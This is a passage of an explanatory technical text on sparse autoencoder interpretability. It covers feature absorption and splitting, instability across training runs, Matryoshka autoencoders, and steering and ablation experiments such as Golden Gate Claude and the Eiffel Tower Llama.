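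Extra training text doesn't help a dictionary learn a feature for a concept unless the text contains enough examples of that concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no dedicated feature for purple underparts in a dictionary for photographs of birds. All the pictures were of birds, but very few of the birds had purple underparts.

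## Whether the narrow unit belongs to the model or to the dictionary

Larger dictionaries add features for rarer concepts. They also divide concepts that smaller dictionaries already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature, which corresponds to two features in the next dictionary and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, and nothing nearby in the smallest dictionary resembles them, so not all of the growth is splitting.

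The three dictionaries have one, two and eleven features for San Francisco, but all three describe the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so these counts can't all match the number of directions the model uses for San Francisco. The model might use one direction for the city, a separate direction for each place in it, or both. If it uses both, a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge activates the direction for the city and another for whatever distinguishes the bridge from the city's other sights. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty may then merge these two directions into one feature.

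### Why the penalty favours narrow features

Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction for the general concept, San Francisco, and $\mathbf{p}$ the direction for what is particular to the bridge. Suppose that both are unit vectors, that they are perpendicular, and that the activation on a token about the bridge is their sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{p}$$

A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, with both features active at strength 1. Both decoder vectors have length 1, so the L1 penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$.

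Another dictionary might have a merged feature that points straight at $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{p}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{x} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{m}$$

This merged feature also rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, but its penalty is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so it has the lower loss. The penalty is in effect the distance travelled to reach $\mathbf{x}$, and the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides.

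The dictionary still needs a feature for San Francisco, because other text about the city contains $\mathbf{g}$ without $\mathbf{p}$. But that feature now has to stay off when the text is about the bridge, or the reconstruction would include the city twice. An encoder can easily learn this. If the city feature's encoder vector is $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p}$, then

$$(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p})\cdot\mathbf{g} = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p})\cdot(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{p}) = 0$$

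so the feature fires normally on other San Francisco text and falls silent on the bridge. This is feature absorption: a feature that appears to mean "San Francisco" actually means "San Francisco, except for the bridge".

The same calculation explains splitting. If the dictionary has room for a merged feature for each part of the city that the text mentions, the general city feature never has to fire, so several narrow features replace it.

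With only these two features, merging works because the bridge never appears without San Francisco. If $\mathbf{p}$ could appear alone, the dictionary would have to build it as $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{g}$, which it can't do because activations can't be negative. Landmarks in a city and members of a category are therefore especially likely to be absorbed.

Training can also reach the merged solution gradually. Suppose that the general feature fires at strength $1-\delta$ on the bridge, and that the narrow feature makes up the difference with the vector $\mathbf{p} + \delta\mathbf{g}$. The penalty is then

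$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved a similar result with a simpler penalty that ignores the length of the decoder vectors. In their version the total falls from 2 to 1, so the incentive is even stronger. Many newer autoencoders have no L1 penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Merging still helps them, because it frees one of those places for another feature.

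### Words that first-letter features miss

Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions. When the four appeared independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered them perfectly. They then made one direction, the child, appear only alongside another, its parent. The parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's decoder vector contained both directions. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the effect was weaker, and the parent's feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

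For a real model, they needed a general concept with indisputable labels, so they chose the first letters of words. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by more examples and a new word to complete. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations for the new word. They then searched Google's dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the feature that best matched each probe. These features varied widely in quality, and no dictionary did as well as the probes.

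Feature 6510 in a dictionary for layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085 fired on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

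To find out whether this mattered to the model, the researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. That effect almost disappeared when they removed the S direction from the feature's vector before switching it off. So the model used the S direction to spell "short", but the dictionary had put that direction into the feature for the word.

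The team counted a word as absorbed if the probe got its letter right, all the main features for that letter were silent, and one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than the rest. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words absorbed}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

This probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the letter. Absorption still occurred in every one of the hundreds of dictionaries tested. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later used the same approach and measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in a dictionary of a common design with about 65,000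 features, 40 of them active on an average token.

Absorption mainly reduces the sensitivity of general features. First-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in dictionaries with few active features, and the reverse in dictionaries with many. In either case, the category "words starting with S, except 'short'" belongs to the dictionary, not to Gemma.

Absorption can't be complete for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for landmarks and for the names of particular bridges were among the five most active on "The Golden Gate Bridge", and they would not have fired if the bridge feature had fully absorbed them. They could still have fired less strongly there than on other landmarks, but ranking features by strength within one phrase can't show whether they did.

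### Taking narrow features apart

If narrow features contain general ones, a second autoencoder should be able to separate them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tried this with a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small. They trained a second autoencoder on the features' decoder vectors to rebuild each vector from about four directions out of a set of 2,304.

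The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into directions for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, as one would expect if large dictionaries combine the features of small ones.

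However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. It had 2,304 directions for 49,152 features, too few to give each person or product its own, so anything unique to Einstein would be in the unexplained 45%. The merged bridge feature in the derivation gets half its squared length from $\mathbf{g}$ and half from $\mathbf{p}$, so an autoencoder that had only the general directions would explain about half of it. The GPT-2 result is what we would expect if narrow features were roughly half general and half particular, but an average over so many kinds of features can't establish this.

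The decomposition also doesn't show where the mixture came from. The autoencoder may have merged separate directions, or GPT-2's own direction for Einstein may lie close to its directions for scientists and Germans. In the second case, a real unit of the model could have general components too.

Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from one to another. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding features like these, one of which detected the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions because they carried information it lacked. Adding a feature that did have a close counterpart tended to make the reconstructions worse because it duplicated information. A larger dictionary therefore has both new concepts and new ways of dividing old ones, much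 like the earthquake and San Francisco features in Claude.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests that dictionaries also combine concepts that aren't nested. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each description needs only one. A "blue square" feature would then be narrow and perfectly specific even if the model handled colour and shape separately. The researchers concluded that no size of dictionary gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task. The dictionaries they tested were all much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

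### Training the same dictionary twice

If a narrow feature is a unit of the model, a second autoencoder trained on that model should find it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the matching with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

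In dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. The researchers also trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical one did not appear in any of the other eight. On average these unshared features were harder to describe, but many made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model could predict quite accurately from its description where it would fire. The closest match to this feature in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

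The 0.7 threshold may exaggerate the disagreement over narrow features. Suppose that one run merges the bridge's own direction $\mathbf{p}$ with a direction for San Francisco, and another merges it with a perpendicular direction for bridges. The cosine similarity between the resulting features is

$$\frac{\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{p}}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{g}_2 + \mathbf{p}}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

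so they would count as different, even if they fired on exactly the same references to the bridge. This can't explain most of the disagreement, though, because Paulo and Belrose report that unshared features usually had little in common with their partners in meaning.

Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, like the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet, agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of activations, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and the largest one for Claude is about 250 times the size of the largest in this study. We don't know which effect would be stronger, so we can't say how likely a second run would be to find the bridge feature again.

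One possible reply is that the dictionaries needed more training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens, but 29% did after 50 million. The reconstructions were already nearly as good at 5 million, so good reconstructions are poor evidence that a dictionary has settled on particular features. They also prove that the features will eventually agree under certain conditions, including that there is only one best set of features. If several sets are equally good, more data can't help. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and still found large differences.

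Ghosh and colleagues describe another recent study, by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstructions or predictions. It also found that these features fall into groups, and that each group covers a region of activation space that reappears in other runs even though the individual features do not. On this account, dictionaries from different runs capture the same important part of the space but divide it into features differently.

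### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts may have no natural divisions. Hue and time of day vary continuously, and a model could represent each as a feature manifold, in this case a curve through several dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines what a sparse autoencoder would do with such a manifold.

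The simplest case is a circle of radius 1. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point on it. A point halfway between up and right needs both features at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. A fifth feature pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to 1. Adding more features would divide the circle into smaller arcs and reduce the average penalty further. Each feature would be narrow, and might well be specific to its arc, but the boundaries of the arcs would come from the autoencoder.

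Common manifolds could therefore take up features that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. To estimate how many, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the $i$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ features cover it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts $D$ that a dictionary of $N$ features discovers grows as

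$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large discovers only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up most of a 100-million-feature dictionary, which discovered only 3 million concepts.

The researchers did not settle whether this happens in practice, and some of their evidence suggests that it doesn't. When they varied the concept's strength as well as its position on the curve, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped gaining from extra features after about two per dimension. Features that divide a manifold finely should also point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but very few features in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B did. In the one dictionary whose near-duplicates the researchers examined closely,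 each near-duplicate's neighbour was a dead feature.

The Golden Gate Bridge is a distinct object, so its feature is unlikely to be an arbitrary division made by the dictionary. It is less clear whether the eleven San Francisco features are arbitrary, because if Claude represents location within the city as something like a map, a dictionary could divide that map into any number of regions. Nobody appears to have tested this.

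### Training dictionaries to keep their general features

If the training loss causes absorption, a different loss might prevent it. Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. The features come in a fixed order, and the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation several times, using only the first $m$ features each time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\Big\|_2^2$$

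For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. (The full loss has another small term that revives dead features, and the autoencoder controls sparsity by keeping only the largest activations.) Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not. If the "starts with S" feature did not fire on the word "short", the "short" feature could make up for it in the full reconstruction but not in the smallest one. That gap would raise the loss, so training would push the general feature to keep firing.

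With 40 features active on an average token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary dictionary. It usually needed only one feature to identify a first letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. Ordinary dictionaries also showed absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. One with 300 features had a feature for female words, including names. In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had a feature for "Lily" and one for female names that still fired on "Lily".

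The drawbacks are moderate. The reconstructions explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Someone also has to choose the sizes, and with fixed sizes nothing in the loss prevents absorption between features in the same group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method addresses only part of the problem, because it doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

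In 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed another remedy as part of their theory of atomic features, which was to use larger dictionaries with more features active at once. In their smallest dictionary for an embedding model, one feature detected at least 88% of the words in each of the groups beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary four times as large, the matching feature still detected every "ah" word but only 24% to 39% of the words in the other three groups, and each of those three groups had its own new feature. In terms of the largest dictionary's features, the new "ab" feature's vector was roughly 0.85 times the direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for "a", much like the merged feature in the derivation.

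The general feature recovered in still larger dictionaries, but those also allowed up to four times as many features to be active on each text. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result from allowing too few active features, at least in embedding models. But allowing more tended to make first-letter features less specific in Gemma, and it reduced the agreement between training runs in Pythia.

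Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose conditions for a good set of features as a whole, including one concept for each feature and one feature for each concept. A dictionary with too few features must combine or omit concepts, while one with too many has duplicate or dead features. Across hundreds of dictionaries, they found that the features responsible for the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A feature for one landmark fires too rarely to be among them, so this criticism applies mainly to broad features.

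### Finer resolution or cuts made by the tool

These results support two readings of the bridge feature. The first is that the model has its own direction for the bridge, which a large dictionary can separate from directions that a small one merges. Small dictionaries would then be less accurate. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries, with about 4,000 features, a feature for "transform" fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. It also had 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features, such as jazz and John Coltrane, so narrow features had not simply replaced broad ones. The first reading also fits the existence of narrow neurons, which can't be products of a dictionary.

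On the other reading, the model represents the bridge by combining broader properties, such as being a bridge, being red and being in San Francisco. The dictionary has a feature for the combination only because training penalizes one active feature less than three. The best evidence is that the boundaries of features change when researchers alter the dictionary's loss, size or random seed, although the language model stays the same. The features can still be meaningful on this reading, just as "blue square" accurately describes a shape even though it combines two properties.

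The following observations would help to decide between these readings for the bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues did not report any of them.

| Test | Result that would favour a unit of the model | Result that would favour a cut made by the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Train the largest dictionary again with a new seed | A feature with nearly the same vector fires on the same passages | No single feature fires on most references to the bridge |
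| Train an even larger dictionary | The bridge feature remains alongside any narrower ones | It disappears, and features for its towers, traffic and history replace it |
| Train a Matryoshka dictionary | A bridge feature and a San Francisco feature both fire on the bridge | Only broader features fire, in combination |
| Subtract the directions for bridges, red things and San Francisco from the feature's vector | The remainder still affects what the model writes about this bridge in particular | The remainder has little effect |

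The narrow unit could also belong partly to the model and partly to the dictionary. In the derivation, the model has a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for the bridge, but the dictionary mixes it with $\mathbf{g}$. A separate feature for $\mathbf{p}$ would fire on exactly the same tokens as the merged feature, so the two would have identical specificity and sensitivity. But the merged feature would add San Francisco as well as the bridge to the residual stream, so only an experiment that changes the model's activations could tell them apart.

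## Testing what the feature does to the model's output

Most of the tests so far show when a feature fires, but not whether the model uses it. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function. The later layers might not use its direction, or they might use another feature that is active on the same text. To find out, researchers change the feature's value while the model runs and see how the output changes.

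### Replacing one feature's value

This kind of intervention is called steering. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. They then replaced the feature's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ in the reconstruction with a chosen value $c$, and added the unchanged error back:

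$$\mathbf{x}' = \Big[\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\Big] + \big(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\big) = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

The later layers receive $\mathbf{x}'$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$. If $\mathbf{x}'$ left out the error, the output could change even with the feature unchanged, because the reconstruction is imperfect.

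Researchers call this clamping, and usually give $c$ as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation on the dictionary's training data. Setting $c$ to zero switches the feature off. A negative $c$ pushes the activations in the opposite direction, although the encoder never produces negative values. A simpler method adds the same multiple of the vector to every token. Clamping adds less where the feature is already active, so the feature ends up with the same value on every token. Researchers can clamp a single neuron in the same way.

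### The bridge at ten times its maximum

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation at every token, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based their description of the feature on texts that activated it, but they steered the model in a conversation where the feature would otherwise have been inactive. The effect therefore matched the description in a kind of text they hadn't used to write it.

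A change in the model's output is evidence of a narrow feature only if the output is as narrow as the feature's label. Broader features can also make a model write about bridges. For example, when the transit infrastructure feature was set to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that would otherwise not have included one. The bridge feature passes a harder test because it made the model write about one particular bridge.

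Steering can also show that a feature does more than introduce a topic. With the code error feature set to three times its maximum, the model predicted an error message for a correct Python function. At minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty function would have given without its bug. In another test, the model was given a function that multiplies 1 by 2. It normally answered 2, but with the addition feature at five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. A feature that only made the model write about arithmetic would not explain that answer.

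These are single examples the researchers chose. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public ask Golden Gate Claude their own questions. Most of its replies mentioned the bridge, whether or not it was relevant. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic said the model had not been told to talk about the bridge or given extra training, so the change in one feature must have caused the behaviour.

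The demonstration showed that the effect extended to a wide variety of prompts, but it included no measured rate or comparison with other ways of producing the same behaviour. It also can't show whether the feature's vector includes a direction for San Francisco in general, because writing about the Golden Gate Bridge naturally involves fog, tolls and the city, and these details would appear either way.

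### Strengths outside the natural range

The bridge feature never reaches ten times its maximum when the model reads ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues typically had to set features outside their observed range to get interesting results, and they mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model.

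One could therefore object that steering doesn't test what the feature normally does. Suppose that at its natural maximum a feature adds 0.3 to the model's score for the word "bridge", before the scores become probabilities. This multiplies the odds of the word by about 1.35, a barely noticeable change. If the effect grows in proportion to the strength, steering at ten times the maximum adds 3 and multiplies the odds by about 20. The steered model would then mention bridges far more often, although the feature makes little difference in ordinary use. The effect might also not be proportional, since the later layers are nonlinear and training never exposed them to such large activations.

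Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed high values because they changed only one feature at a time. On ordinary text about the bridge, features for landmarks and for San Francisco are probably active too, and a single feature has to make up for their absence. This is plausible, but it implies that the bridge feature is normally only one of several features that lead the model to write about the bridge.

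The objection to extreme values is stronger against claims about how much a feature matters than against claims about what it represents. A large push in an arbitrary direction should damage the text, but there is no reason it would make the text about one bridge in California. An extreme value can therefore show what a direction represents to the later layers. Measuring how much the model relies on that direction requires experiments at natural strengths.

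### The Eiffel Tower in an open model

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The feature came from layer 15 of 32, and Neuronpedia lists 131,072 features in its dictionary. The examples that activate the feature most strongly all refer to the Eiffel Tower, and the highest activation is 4.77.

Louapre added the feature's vector to the activations at different strengths. A language model then graded the answers from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the user's instruction and being fluent.

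| Strength | Multiple of the feature's maximum | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Up to about 1 | Almost the same answers as without steering |
| 5 to 10 | About 1 to 2 | The tower appears, but fluency and instruction following fall abruptly |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | The best overall score |
| Well above 10 | More than 2 | Fewer mentions of the tower, then gibberish such as a repeated letter "E" |

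Steering had almost no visible effect at strengths that the feature reaches on ordinary text. The useful range was also narrow and depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model answered as if it were a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, its answer clearly mentioned the tower at 11 but seemed at most vaguely inspired by French food and culture at 8. The feature's vector could include something about France in general that shows at lower strengths than the tower does, but one answer is weak evidence for that.

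Ten times this feature's maximum would be about 48, roughly three times the length of a typical activation vector at that layer. Louapre found that strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and could not explain how Anthropic had used such high multiples without the same result. Perhaps the bridge feature's maximum is much smaller relative to Claude's activations. If so, the length of the added vector relative to the activation would be a better unit for comparing models than a multiple of the maximum. The best strength for the tower was about half the length of the activation.

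On 400 new prompts, steering at 8.5 scored 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Louapre combined the three grades for each answer using the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

which is zero if any grade is zero. The average was 0.44, while simply instructing the unsteered model to mention the tower scored 1.67. The harmonic mean of the three average grades would be about 1.0, so the much lower figure of 0.44 implies that many individual answers failed completely on at least one measure. The feature can produce the right landmark, but not reliably.

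Clamping the feature led to more mentions of the tower than adding its vector did, without making the answers less fluent. Penalising repeated words also helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers at once was only marginally better than steering one, perhaps because the features duplicate one another. If so, Templeton and colleagues' explanation for needing high values doesn't easily apply to this model, although steering features for related concepts might still have helped.

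### Switching features off at their natural strengths

An ablation sets an active feature to zero, which avoids extreme values. If the model uses the feature, the output should get worse in a way that fits the feature's description. Templeton and colleagues tested this with their sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completed with "Sacramento". They switched off each active feature, one token at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell.

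The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The sentence doesn't name the team, city or state, so the model must have inferred them. Four of the five features concern a single person, place or team, and together they cover most of the steps from the player to the answer. Ablation shows which features carry these intermediate results, but not how many neurons help recall them.

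Running the model again for every feature and token is slow, so the researchers also used an approximation called attribution. It multiplies a feature's activation by the effect that a small change along its decoder vector would have on the model's preference:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

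Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a word before conversion to a probability. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its vector raises the difference by 0.5 per unit, its attribution is 1. Switching the feature off should therefore reduce the model's preference for "Sacramento" by about 1.

On this prompt and one about a person's emotions, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of ablation, while activation strength had a correlation of only 0.12. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the California feature was crucial to the answer but ranked 97th by activation strength, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most. Activation strength can therefore be a poor guide to how much a feature affects the answer.

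A general association with Kobe Bryant could explain these results. To check this, the researchers changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The expected answer begins with "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers now had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. So the model relied on the place features when the question required a place and on the team feature when it required a team. This shift is much better evidence that the features have specific functions than one successful ablation.

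The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison words, the most important features were sometimes about trivia questions or geography in general, and other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps. The researchers also did not report an ablation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Such a test could involve switching the feature off while the model answers questions about that bridge and then similar questions about the Bay Bridge. If only the answers about the Golden Gate Bridge got worse, this would show that the model uses the feature for that one bridge. If neither set got worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because other features or the unexplained part of the activation might contain the same information.

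### Replacing a place and recognising a name

In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how features in different layers influence one another, using a tool that predicts the outputs of MLP blocks instead of rebuilding the residual stream. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

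This replacement tests specificity in a way that amplifying or removing a feature does not. If the Texas features had supplied only general information about geography, the model would not have named the new state's capital after they were replaced. The rest of the computation still looked up a capital, but from a different input. However, the researchers changed groups of related features together, so the experiment doesn't show that any single feature represents Texas.

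A model's answers to questions about people also depend on features that aren't specific to any one person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They found some features that were active on names the model knew facts about, and others active on unfamiliar names. Steering with these features could make a model refuse to answer questions about a known name, or invent facts about an unknown one. The dictionaries came from the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat model, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

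When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "basketball", but it declined to answer the same question about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for known answers suppressed them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model consistently answered that he plays chess.

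A feature that fires on "Michael Jordan" could represent Jordan or just that the name is familiar. Checking whether it also fires on other famous names would distinguish the two. So would steering the model with the feature. Only a Jordan feature should supply facts about Jordan, while a familiarity feature should make the model more willing to answer whether or not it knows the facts.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

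Steering doesn't require an autoencoder. Given texts with and without a concept, one can subtract the average activation on the second set from the average on the first, and steer with the difference:

$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}_{\text{with}}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{mean}_{\text{without}}(\mathbf{x})$$

Templeton and colleagues tried this for seven concepts, with only one or two texts on each side. Steering with features had worked for all seven, but the difference vectors worked about as well for only two. The comparison favoured features because the researchers had picked cases where feature steering already worked. They also warned that the result might not hold with more data.

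In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from feature labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, and generated 144 labelled training examples per concept. For each concept, they chose the steering strength that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others. These were the average overall scores, combined from three grades in the same way as Louapre's.

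| Method | Steering score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Instructing the model in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| A single direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |

Prompting is hard to beat because these models are trained to follow instructions, and a feature can have a real effect without steering as well as a prompt does. The difference of averages is a fairer comparison because it also adds one vector to the activations, and it did better than the features. Wu and colleagues attributed the features' poor results at least partly to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. If the label is wrong, a feature may steer the output toward the concept its direction represents and still score zero.

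They also used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so the features that were better at detecting concepts were no better at producing them.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features from output features. They begin with the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector would promote most if it acted directly on the model's final scores, a technique known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in this list. For the output score, they steer the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

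$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is high if steering makes one of the listed tokens very likely to come next.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had high scores on both measures. A feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Input features were most common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third.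 Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Much of this difference doesn't come from the selection, because Arad and colleagues' scores were already 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The selection does help identify features that steer well, but it doesn't improve the others, and the filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter.

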